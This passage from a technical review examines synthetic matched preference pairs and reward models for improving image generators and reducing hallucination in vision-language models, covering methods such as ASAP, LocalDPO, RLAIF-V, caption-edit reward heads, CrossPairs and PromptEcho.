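|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.7% | 28.9% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| People | 45.2% | 26.8% | 97.5% | 85.7% |

This is the best evidence that ASAP works. Human judgments showed a larger improvement on FLUX.1-dev than Gemini's did, and for both generators, people preferred the images made with ASAP training more often than those made without it. Li and colleagues randomised the order of images in those comparisons, but don't say whether people who judged single images knew which generator had made them.

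Gemini agreed with people in 82% of cases, which the team takes as support for using it as the judge. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure combines pass/fail and pairwise verdicts, and people failed nearly all of the SDXL images. A judge that failed every SDXL image and passed every FLUX.1-dev image without examining the images would match people on about 78% of the pass/fail verdicts, assuming equal numbers from all four generators.

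The human evaluation also covers only the untrained generators and the complete method. The comparison between the four kinds of pairs relies on Gemini's judgments alone. The large differences on FLUX.1-dev are probably real, since Gemini's judgments matched people's on the direction of ASAP's effect, but the smaller ones might not be.

People still see wrong anatomy in more than a quarter of the images from the trained FLUX.1-dev and in most of those from the trained SDXL. Where the untrained generator draws a badly deformed body, the trained one often separates fused fingers but still gets the body part wrong. It can also draw a plausible hand making the wrong gesture, for example when the prompt asks for someone counting to five.

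### Damage that a generator would really produce

DPO makes the damaged images less likely. That helps only if the generator would otherwise produce similar images, so the damage should resemble the generator's own mistakes.

Li and colleagues show real failures next to damaged images with the same kind of error, such as extra or missing fingers and malformed faces. They chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how often the damage resembles real failures. The lower error rate on new prompts is better evidence of a resemblance, because damage unlike any real failure would presumably have had little effect. The team acknowledges that its pairs don't cover every kind of anatomical error. Counting each type of error before and after training would show which ones the pairs miss.

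Another risk is that the generator learns to avoid signs of repainting instead of bad anatomy. An inpainting model may leave a slightly different texture or a faint edge, and these traces appear only in the rejected image. Wu and colleagues seem to have had this problem with video. When they added more noise to one version of a clip than to the other before restoring both, the DPO loss fell quickly but the generated videos didn't improve. They suspect that the generator had learned to recognise statistical differences between the two versions.

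Shortcuts of this kind can't account for all of ASAP's gain, because people saw fewer anatomical errors, but the shortcuts could still waste part of the training. Repainting the same region in the preferred image too, with correct anatomy, could prevent this by leaving the same traces in both images.

*Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator itself to produce the damage. Its method, LocalDPO, starts from 63,000 high-quality real video clips. A program draws random closed shapes on a clip, adds heavy noise, and has the untrained generator restore the clip. After every denoising step, it replaces everything outside the shapes with the original clip at the same noise level. The result matches the original except inside the shapes, where the generator has filled in its own content. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*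 (April 2025) also used real clips as the preferred videos, but made the rejected ones with artificial distortions such as reversed playback, shuffled frames and noise.

LocalDPO adds a regional DPO term, which counts errors only inside the shapes, to an ordinary DPO term and some fine-tuning on the real clips. On the generator CogVideoX-2B, it raised an automatic score for image quality from 0.659 to 0.708. Without the regional term, the score was about 0.65, slightly below the original generator's. This agrees with the results on FLUX.1-dev, where plain DPO on matched pairs didn't improve general quality either. Pairing real clips with entirely generated ones also didn't help (0.658). Twenty people mostly preferred LocalDPO's videos to those from fine-tuning and from ordinary DPO.

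Random shapes often land on a patch of sky or wall, where the generator makes few mistakes. *GenLPO* (2026), a method for generated driving videos, instead chooses regions where the generator has made an error, such as a mismatched object or inconsistent geometry. ASAP comes close to this by choosing body parts that generators are known to draw badly, such as hands, but it doesn't check where a particular generator went wrong.

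### Misspelled words and real photographs

Written text suits matched pairs well because a program can make an error just by changing letters. For Di3PO, Reddy and colleagues changed 20% of the characters in a word, then asked the generator Imagen 3 for a picture with two panels that share a background, one showing the correct word and the other the misspelled one. Without any human labeling, software cuts the picture in half and Gemini 2.5 checks that the backgrounds match and the words differ slightly.

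The team trained SDXL on 300 such pairs and used text-recognition software to read its images for 2,000 new prompts.

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct images only | 0.721 |
| DPO, backgrounds differ | 0.745 |
| DPO, backgrounds match | 0.646 |

DPO improved the spelling when the backgrounds matched but made it slightly worse when they differed, which strongly supports matching. Reddy and colleagues report only measures of text, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO harmed the rest of the picture, as the blur test suggests it might. They chose the type of misspelling to fit SDXL, which tends to repeat or leave out letters, and they note that another generator might need different errors.

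Chen and colleagues aim to improve general quality, not just anatomy, and use professional photographs as the preferred images. Software finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old inpainting model, repaints that region, usually badly. Before DPO, a warm-up stage trains the generator to favour real photographs over its own images, because the two differ so much at the start.

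With 512 pairs, this raised the HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 10.03 to 12.77, while DPO on 851,000 pairs with human votes reached 10.79. But the local damage contributed little to such gains. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which started at 5.98, the repainted pairs alone raised the score to 6.11, the warm-up alone to 6.83, and the two together to 7.33. Replacing the repainted images with new ones generated from the same captions still gave 7.09. For general quality, a good preferred image seems to matter more than a close match between the two images in a pair. The team did not measure anatomy, where Li and colleagues' comparison found that a close match made a much larger difference.

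The photographs may not be essential either. When Chen and colleagues used popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai as the preferred images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 8.67, higher than with photographs. Because HPSv3 was trained on votes, part of that lead may reflect voters' preference for the polished look of such images.

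## Changing one fact in a caption to make a training pair

Changing one word is enough to make a true description of a picture false. This is much easier than damaging the picture itself, which takes an image generator to redraw the hand and people to check the result. The true and false descriptions form a matched pair, and a developer knows which one is better without asking anyone. These pairs help with vision-language models, which often describe things that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination.

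### From corrected answers to automatic feedback

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people make such pairs by hand. Annotators took a VLM's answers and rewrote only the parts that were wrong. An answer averaged 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The team describes the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum:

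difference = real preference + superficial bias + random variation in wording.

A vote between two independently written answers mixes all three, while a correction mostly reflects the real preference. The team trained a VLM on 1,400 corrected answers, using a form of DPO that weights the corrected words five times as heavily as the rest.

On 146 test questions, people found hallucinated objects in 21.9% of the trained model's answers, down from 33.6%. This is the 34.8% relative reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell proportionally less, from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of that drop came from fine-tuning on an ordinary question-answering dataset, which lowered the rate to 65.1% without any corrections. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since plain DPO reached 57.5% without it.

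*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the annotators with an open VLM. The model in training responds to the same question several times with different random seeds, so its responses share a style. A language model splits each response into single claims, such as the time on a clock, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. The open VLM answers these questions, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

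People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by checking single claims, compared with 66.7% when the VLM judged whole answers. In a test on image descriptions, 10.1% of the trained model's answers mentioned an absent object when the sampled answers were matched in style, compared with 25.7% when they were not. In the main experiment, this rate fell from 54.5% to 10.5% for the VLM LLaVA 1.5, below the 12.6% of the larger model that supplied the labels.

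### A reward model with a few thousand parameters

In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, did without both the annotators and the labelling model. Their starting point was Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, who had trained a reward model for text to prefer the real continuation of a web page to the continuation of a different page. For images, they took human-written captions from a public dataset and had a program introduce errors. In a caption about brown horses next to a red fence, for example, the program turns the fence blue and leaves every other word alone. The main set of 15,000 pairs contains these edits:

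- a change to one word for a colour, number, size or position (50%)
- a change to every word for a colour, number or position (15%)
- a new ending, taken from another caption (17%)
- sentences in a different order, with about 30% of them left out (10%)
- a whole caption from another image (8%)

The program makes 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core.

The reward model is a frozen Qwen3-VL with one small addition. The VLM reads the image, the prompt and the caption, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The team takes the lists from one middle layer and averages them over the caption's tokens to get h. The reward is

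s = w · h,

where w is a list of weights, called a linear head. Training adjusts only w, which has 2,048 entries for the smallest model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss on batches of eight pairs, and compares every real caption in a batch with every edited one:

loss = (1/64) Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ( β (sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻) ), with β = 0.1.

Here sᵢ⁺ is the score of real caption i and sⱼ⁻ is the score of edited caption j. Eight of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own edited copy. The other 56 are between captions of different images, so matched pairs make up only an eighth of the training signal.

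The choice of layer mattered a lot. The best layer was four before the last in the 2-billion-parameter (2B) model, six before the last in the 4B model, and twelve before the last in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks answers as people do. Li and colleagues used this benchmark to choose the layer, so human preferences did play a small part in the method. They did not use their two other benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and MMRB2, to make any choices.

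On VL-RewardBench, the 32B version chose correctly 72.4% of the time, against 65.8% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. The frozen VLM is also a better judge without the head. On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.6% when it wrote out its verdicts and 59.9% with the head. The head's main advantage is that it needs only one pass per answer and generates no text.

The team also compared its edits with pairs from Yu and colleagues' RLAIF-V dataset. With 15,000 pairs of each, a head on the 2B model scored 58.4% after training on edits and 54.4% after training on RLAIF-V. But the edited captions are 2.4 times as long, so the first head was trained on far more text. When the team updated the whole VLM, not just the head, the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%. So the claim that free edits work better than curated pairs holds only when the VLM is frozen.

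### The edits define the reward

Li and colleagues show exactly what an ideal reward model, one that can assign any score to any caption, learns when it is trained only to prefer real captions to edited ones.

Take two captions a and b for the same image. Let p(a) be the probability that a real caption for this image is a, and q(a) the probability that an edited caption is a. In training, a appears as the real caption and b as the edited one with a frequency proportional to p(a)q(b). The reverse happens in proportion to p(b)q(a). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score difference reproduces these odds:

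β (s(a) − s(b)) = log [ p(a) q(b) / ( p(b) q(a) ) ].

One formula satisfies this for all pairs of captions at once:

s(x, y) = (1/β) log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + constant,

where x is the image with its prompt and y is the caption. In words, the ideal score measures how much more common a caption is among real captions of the image than among edited ones. Statisticians call this a density ratio. Truth doesn't appear in the formula, so a false statement lowers the score only if the edits make it more common.

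The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for a picture of two horses beside a red fence. Suppose people get the fence's colour and the number of horses each right 90% of the time, independently. The only edit swaps red and blue, and β is 1.

| Caption | Share of real captions | Share of edited captions | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two horses, red fence | 81% | 9% | +2.2 |
| Two horses, blue fence | 9% | 81% | −2.2 |
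| Three horses, red fence | 9% | 1% | +2.2 |
| Three horses, blue fence | 1% | 9% | −2.2 |

A caption that gets the red fence right but wrongly says there are three horses scores as high as the correct caption, because the edits never change the number. Wrong numbers are equally common in the original and edited captions, so they cancel out of the ratio. A developer who wants to reward correct counting has to edit numbers too.

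The formula is only a guide to what the real heads learn. It doesn't cover the comparisons between a caption and its own copy, which pull the scores away from the ratio. In an example with two captions, Li and colleagues calculate that these comparisons reduce the ideal gap from 2.77 to 2.40. A linear head also can't assign arbitrary scores. If training includes a standard penalty on the size of w, the best head satisfies

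w = (β/λ) × average of [ σ(−β w · d) d ], with d = h⁺ − h⁻,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and d is the difference between the features of a real and an edited caption. The factor σ(−β w · d) is the probability that the head still assigns to the wrong order, so pairs it gets wrong count most. The optimiser that the team used doesn't follow this equation exactly, but the head still learns from nothing except these differences.

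### What different edits teach

If every wrong caption comes from another image, the density ratio compares how common a caption is for this image with how common it is in general, which mostly measures whether the topic fits. An accurate and an inaccurate caption about horses can then get the same score. In the experiment, a model trained only on pairs whose wrong caption came from another image got 99% of new pairs of the same kind right, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model. That difference is well within sampling error, but the training clearly didn't help. This run updated the whole language model, not just a head. The same kind of run with mixed edits scored 58.2%.

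Captions written by a VLM are also poor negatives. When Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images, it scored 36.0%, far below chance, and picked captions with more hallucinations than a random choice would. The head had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a VLM wrote both answers. RLAIF-V avoids this problem because both answers in a pair come from the same model.

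To test whether the choice of edits matters even among similar ones, the team ranked the pairs in one set by how much the edit lowered CLIP's measure of the match between image and caption. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. (The abstract describes these as halves.) The heads scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3% respectively. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a gap of nearly three standard errors with 749 pairs. The order was reversed on the reasoning part, at 63.4% and 56.8%, but that gap is less certain because there are only 317 pairs.

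The split doesn't cleanly separate subtle edits from obvious ones. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit comes after that cutoff, and the bottom quarter consists of such pairs. The heads may differ because one was trained on edits near the beginning of captions and the other on edits near the end. Either way, two samples of the same edits produced different rewards, and the average score on one benchmark didn't show the difference.

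Length is a larger problem because most edits don't change the caption's length, so those matched pairs contain no information about whether longer answers are better. The effect of length on a head's score then depends on the comparisons between different images and on the VLM's features. In the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely decides the result, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. This one category put the 8B head behind overall (65.9% against 70.8%), although the 8B head did better in the five categories the team uses for comparison (65.8% against 60.2%).

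A head might also learn to spot edits without using the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that a model that never saw the images could still pick out the true captions in several benchmarks, because the false captions were made by rules and differed from natural ones. Some of Li and colleagues' edits have the same weakness, such as one that turns a black motorcycle purple. Li and colleagues don't report a test with the images removed, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from judging which caption sounds more plausible.

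A model may also learn to penalise any edit, true or false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues found this in versions of CLIP trained on false edits (*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, 2024). For a picture of brown grass, one such model gave "chestnut grass" a lower score than "blue grass". Adding harmless edits to the training data reduced the problem. Li and colleagues' heads don't seem to have this problem. When an edit kept the caption true, the 2B head preferred the original 51% of the time and the 8B head only 29% of the time. Oddly, the 8B head usually preferred the edited wording, for some reason unrelated to truth.

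### Training on the model's own mistakes

A head trained on edits gives higher scores to captions that look less like edited ones. But a developer picking the best of several VLM captions is choosing among captions that no program has edited. Li and colleagues tested this case by having VLMs write 16 captions for each of 1,000 prompts with COCO photographs. The table gives the share of chosen captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, averaged over two sets of prompts and two VLMs.

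| How the caption is chosen | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| The VLM's default caption | 37% |
| Random choice among 16 | 39% |
| Head trained on edits (8B) | 40% |
| Head trained on the VLMs' own mistakes (2B) | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

The head trained on edits ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but it did no better than chance at picking the most accurate of 16 unedited captions.

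The more successful head learned from 3,462 pairs of the VLMs' own outputs, each with one better and one worse answer to the same prompt. Programs labeled the pairs automatically. For captions, they compared the objects mentioned with a list of those in the photograph. For questions in mathematics and other subjects, which made up 70% of the pairs, they compared the answer with the answer key. This head reduced hallucination by 5.1 points relative to the default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On prompts left out of its training, the reduction was 4.1 points.

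The checkers need no new annotation, but they rely on object labels and answer keys that people made earlier. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also reuse human labels in *Spatial Preference Rewarding for MLLMs Spatial Understanding*. They have a VLM describe regions of an image, score the descriptions using CLIP, a detector and existing object boxes, and train the VLM by DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring descriptions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) also keeps its training pairs close to what the model would write.

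For the captions, the same program supplied the labels and measured the result, so the improvement means fewer mentions of absent objects from COCO's categories. The measurement doesn't cover wrong colours or actions, and the team didn't check whether the chosen captions left out more true details.

The approach also worked for choosing among generated images. The generator Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector decided which images passed. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with an 8B head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector raised the pass rate by 5.4 points, though the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3. Choosing with CLIP raised it by 3.0 points, so the head's advantage over CLIP could be due to chance.

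The team also made matched pairs of images by changing one detail in the prompt and generating both versions with Qwen-Image from the same noise. Heads trained on these pairs gained 2.5 points. The 2B version identified the right image 94% of the time when the edit replaced an object, but only 71% when it changed something smaller, such as a colour or a count. The 8B version reached 79% on these smaller changes, which remained the hardest even with matched pairs.

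All these gains come from choosing among finished outputs. Training a model on the choices was less successful. DPO on pairs picked by a head trained on edits lowered the share of the VLM's captions that mention an absent object from 44.6% to 39.0%. But DPO on randomly ordered pairs of its captions also lowered the share, to 41.2%, and pairs labelled by the checkers did no better than random ones, at 41.4%. Training Qwen-Image on selected images did not measurably improve it.

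### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

The head trained on the VLMs' own mistakes chose better captions than the head trained on edits, but it scored lower on VL-RewardBench (61.5% compared with 67.9%) and on the benchmark's hallucination part (68.8% compared with 76.9%), so a developer relying on these scores would have picked the less useful head. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that scores fell on every reward benchmark, but the score on the reasoning part of MMRB2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. The decline may be avoidable, since on the 4B model, continuing training from the head trained on edits left both main benchmark scores almost unchanged. However, the team doesn't report how well the resulting head chooses captions.

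The mismatch probably arises because benchmark pairs contain answers from other models, often with clear differences, while a developer has to compare similar answers from one model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same concern about training. A reward model scores only outputs of the model being trained, so its accuracy on other outputs may be misleading. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation, in experiments with language models, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

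Benchmarks are still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several text answers, and calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also cite a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench scores and success at picking correct answers to hard questions, for VLMs that write out their verdicts. Those VLMs probably differ much more in ability than the heads in Li and colleagues' tests, which were often only a few points apart. A developer can use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, then compare the rest on outputs from the model whose work they will score.

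### One image with a true and a false prompt

HPSv3 predicts votes well but did worse than a plain VLM in most of the caption tests described earlier. Ma and colleagues report that it predicts 76.9% of the votes in its own test set, far more than PickScore or HPSv2. But Su and colleagues found that when the false caption swapped the attributes of two objects, HPSv3 picked the true caption 72.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

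Su and colleagues tried several ways to train on votes without losing such abilities. Averaging the weights of the original and trained models didn't help. They also tried training the VLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an image fits its prompt, instead of adding a new output for the score. This preserved most of the abilities but predicted votes about two points less accurately. So in November 2026 they proposed adding a different kind of data, which they call CrossPairs. Ordinary votes compare two images for one prompt, while each CrossPair has one image and two prompts, one true and one false.

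To see why this helps, split the reward for image x and prompt c into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

Here a(x) is the image's average reward over all prompts, which includes its general visual appeal, and m(x, c) is the rest, which depends on how well the image fits this prompt. For an ordinary pair with a winning image x₁ and a losing image x₂, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on

a(x₁) − a(x₂) + m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c).

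A reward model can make this difference large by learning only which image looks better. For one image with a true prompt c₁ and a false prompt c₂, the difference is

m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

Both prompts in a pair go with the same image, so the image's general appeal cancels and the reward model has to learn which prompt fits. Artifacts largely cancel too, because they don't depend on the prompt. These pairs therefore teach the model very little about artifacts, which require other data, such as damaged copies of images.

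A preference for plausible prompts doesn't cancel, so the reward model could still learn to pick the more natural wording without using the image. This preference would waste part of the training data, but it does little direct harm in training a generator because it adds the same amount to the score of every image in a group.

The team made 37,444 same-image pairs from existing datasets:

- **Attributes.** For rendered scenes of simple shapes, the false prompt swaps attributes between objects. Another set swaps colours, such as a black mug with red liquid and a red mug with black liquid.
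- **Positions.** For photographs, the false prompt reverses a relation, such as left and right.
- **Counts.** For other photographs, the false prompt gives a number that is one too high or too low.

These pairs made up 24% of the training data, and the rest were votes from the ImageReward dataset. The team trained the top nine layers of a 2B Qwen3 model on this data, with and without the same-image pairs.

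| Test | Before training | Votes only | Votes and same-image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting votes | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | 93.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Relations (CVBench) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Counting (CVBench) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Average of all eight visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |

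Training on votes most harmed the model's ability to judge positions and match attributes to objects, and barely affected counting. The same-image pairs restored most of the lost ability and improved counting well beyond its original level, without making the model worse at predicting votes. But accuracy on the CVBench test of relations fell further.

These tests have the same form as the new training pairs, with one image and a false caption, so they favour the method. MJ-Bench is a better check because it uses pairs of generated images that people have judged on how well they match the prompt. The same-image pairs raised accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0%, and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting. The pair format accounts for only part of the benefit. When the team trained on the same datasets as ordinary question answering, alongside the votes, the visual average was 82.2% and vote prediction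 was 65.2%. *SmolVLM2*, a VLM of similar size from another family, showed the same loss and a partial recovery. It fell from 76.1% to 69.4% with votes alone, but only to 73.6% with the added pairs.

### Effects on the generated images

Su and colleagues compared their reward model with HPSv3 by having each choose the best of 50 images for every GenEval prompt.

| | HPSv3 | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
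| Size of the underlying VLM | 7B | 2B |
| Predicting votes (ImageReward dataset) | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Average of the visual tests | 76.5% | 85.3% |
| GenEval, images from SD-Turbo | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| GenEval, images from FLUX.1-Schnell | 75.5% | 78.1% |

The new reward model led HPSv3 by 2.1 and 2.6 points, and the average of all the rival reward models by about 4 points. With only four images to choose from, its lead over the best rival was within the noise. Su and colleagues say that HPSv3 used six times as many preference pairs as their model, but their own figures of about 1.3 million for HPSv3 and 157,209 for theirs imply eight times as many. They note that this isn't a controlled comparison of efficiency, because the models and datasets differ in other ways.

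They then trained two generators on the rewards for 50 iterations. On GenEval, the new reward beat the others by an average of 5.5 points and brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 61.5%. To make the task harder, the team ran the generator with only 10 denoising steps and without the usual technique for strengthening the prompt's influence. Yang and colleagues list 63% for the same generator without further training, so the reward may mostly have recovered quality that those settings had removed. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, the new reward also gave the best average, with its clearest lead on positions and counts and no clear lead on colours.

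The most informative comparison is with a version of the reward model trained only on votes, which differs from the full version only in lacking the same-image pairs. Both versions predict 66.3% of the votes, and they performed similarly when choosing among finished images. But when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on the votes-only version, its GenEval score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50, while training on the full version raised the score steadily. Testing a reward model on a generator's own images can therefore also miss a weakness that appears only once the generator starts training on the reward.

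## A frozen vision-language model as the reward

Training a VLM on votes can weaken its ability to judge positions and to match attributes to objects. Freezing the VLM preserves those abilities, but the developer still needs a way to turn them into a score. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He et al., 2026) shows a frozen VLM the generated image and measures how likely the VLM would be to write the original prompt as a description. The method needs no human labels or reward-model training.

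### Reading the prompt back from the picture

The VLM receives the image x and a fixed request q, "Describe this image in detail." It doesn't write an answer. The trainer feeds it the original prompt c one token at a time, as if the prompt were the answer, and records the probability that the VLM gave to each token. The reward is the average log-probability,

R(x, c) = (1/n) Σ log p(c_t | c_1 … c_(t−1), x, q),

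where c_t is the t-th of the prompt's n tokens. The reward is never above zero, and a higher value means that the prompt is easier to predict from the image. It takes a single pass through the VLM and involves no random sampling.

Take the prompt "woman in a red coat" and two images that differ only in the colour of the coat. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Red coat: probability | Red coat: log | Blue coat: probability | Blue coat: log |
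|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| in | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| a | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| red | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| coat | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Average | | −0.54 | | −1.28 |

The wrong colour lowers the reward by 0.74. A 300-word prompt has roughly 400 tokens, so the same mistake would lower the reward by only 0.009. A long prompt may mention the coat again, but the VLM would already have "red" in its context, so most of the penalty probably comes from the first mention.

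Dividing by 400 shrinks all differences between images of the same prompt equally, so it does no harm in itself. The harm comes from variation in the other tokens. Suppose each of them varies independently from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the short prompt, the other four tokens add noise of 0.4 to the total, far less than the 3.7 that the wrong colour takes off. In the long prompt, the noise is 4.0. If two images differ only in coat colour and this noise, the one with the blue coat gets the higher reward about 26% of the time. The other words in the prompt dilute the effect of the colour, as competing features do in a vote.

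Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, independently developed nearly the same reward and raised the same concern about long prompts. One possible fix is to subtract each token's average log-probability across the group of images, then divide by that token's standard deviation, but they point out that this can reduce the emphasis on the most informative words. If the log-probability of "red" varies widely because some images show a blue coat, dividing by its standard deviation shrinks that difference.

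They also tested which words become less probable when the image contains an error. When the prompt asked for two cats and the image had five, the drop was mainly in the probability of "Two". When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply. These are large errors, and the test used only four pairs of images for each type, so it gives little evidence about whether the model can tell five fingers from six.

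Some words are easy to predict without looking at the image, but this raises the score of every image in a group by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the images compare. Consistent with this, *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that text probabilities were robust match scores for choosing an image to fit a text, but favoured common texts when choosing a text to fit an image.

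### Training on 100,000 machine-written captions

Liu and colleagues collected about 100,000 high-quality images and had Qwen3-VL-32B describe each in 200 to 400 words. The captions became the training prompts, and the images were no longer needed. The same VLM, given the same request, then supplied the reward. They trained two generators, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, each of which made eight images per prompt. Training on 32 GPUs took about 100 hours for Z-Image and 200 for Qwen-Image-2512.

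In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash compared images from each generator before and after training, using 2,000 held-out captions. The trained Z-Image won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net win rate of +26.8 points. Qwen-Image-2512 had a net win rate of +16.2 points. The held-out captions have the same style and source as the training prompts, so public benchmarks are a better test of whether the improvement carries over to other prompts.

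| Measure | Z-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval: attribute binding | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| GenEval: counting | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.68 |
| GenEval: position | 0.41 → 0.52 | 0.47 → 0.55 |
| GenEval: overall | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 86.90 → 87.92 | 87.32 → 87.49 |
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 → 88.50 | 84.89 → 85.50 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 → 88.94 | 83.25 → 86.46 |

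Attribute binding means giving each object its own colour, which is the ability missing in the blue coat example. GenEval uses short prompts and an object detector, so these gains don't depend on the style of the captions or on a VLM's output. Dilution evidently didn't stop the generators from learning about colours and counts, perhaps because the 100,000 captions often repeat the same kinds of detail.

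### Asking the same model for a score

A more obvious way to use a frozen VLM is to ask it how well the image fits the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same VLM and the same generator, Z-Image. The trained generator won 28.0% of comparisons with the untrained one, lost 31.3% and tied 40.8%, a net result of −3.3 points. Its attribute binding score stayed at 0.59. The VLM often gave all eight images the same score, which left the generator nothing to learn from. The high share of ties also suggests that training changed the generator very little.

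The comparison is a little unfair to scoring because Liu and colleagues tested only written scores. A trainer can avoid most ties by using the probability that the VLM assigns to "yes", as ArtifactReward does. Huang and colleagues provide a stronger comparison with AlphaGRPO, which breaks the prompt into questions and combines the VLM's confidence in the answers. On the generator BAGEL, their version of the reward beat AlphaGRPO by 6.3 points on TIIF-Bench and 3.3 on GenEval.

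Rewarding correct answers to questions about the prompt can keep a small detail from losing weight as the prompt gets longer. In *CapRL++* (2026), a VLM answers multiple-choice questions about the prompt by looking only at the generated image, and the reward is its accuracy. If one of ten questions asks about the colour of a coat, an image with the wrong colour loses a tenth of the maximum reward, however long the prompt is.

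Liu and colleagues also replaced the 32B VLM with an 8B model from the same family. The net win rate fell from +26.8 to +18.3 points and the overall GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.77, though the smaller VLM did slightly better on TIIF-Bench's short prompts (89.08 against 88.50). They conclude that the reward improves with the size of the VLM. But both runs used captions written by the 32B model, so only the larger VLM was scoring captions it had written. Liu and colleagues argue that captions and reward should come from the same VLM, so this mismatch may explain part of the gap.

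Huang and colleagues compared nine VLMs and found that larger ones were not always better. The external VLMs ranged from 4B to 235B parameters, and the best had 30B. BAGEL can both read and generate images, and using its own reading ability as the reward beat the 30B model by 1.2 points on GenEval and 2.1 on GenEval 2. They attribute this to the close match between BAGEL's reading and generation halves. That match could be a weakness for fine detail if both halves miss the same flaws.

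### Details that the prompt leaves out

Like the Arena team's checklists, this reward depends on what the prompt mentions, so a sixth finger on the woman's hand lowers it little or not at all. It may fall only if the VLM detects the extra finger and would normally mention it, because the VLM might then move some probability to a continuation such as "with six fingers". Captions of 200 to 400 words cover far more than an ordinary prompt, but a description of a good photograph rarely states that a hand has five fingers.

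None of the PromptEcho tests measured artifacts. Gemini had instructions to ignore aesthetics and realism, the public benchmarks measure how well images match the prompt, and the team reports no human ratings. The reward clearly reduces prompt mismatches, but its effect on artifacts is unknown. Adding a question about artifacts is not an easy fix, because general-purpose VLMs often report flaws in clean images.

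The reward in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit rule against unrequested objects. The prompts describe coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background, and a program finds the shapes from the pixels and checks each requirement. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward raised its accuracy on such scenes from 2.8% to 28.3%, and also improved counting and positioning on natural prompts. The program can detect an extra circle without a learned model, but nobody has an equally simple rule for detecting an extra finger.

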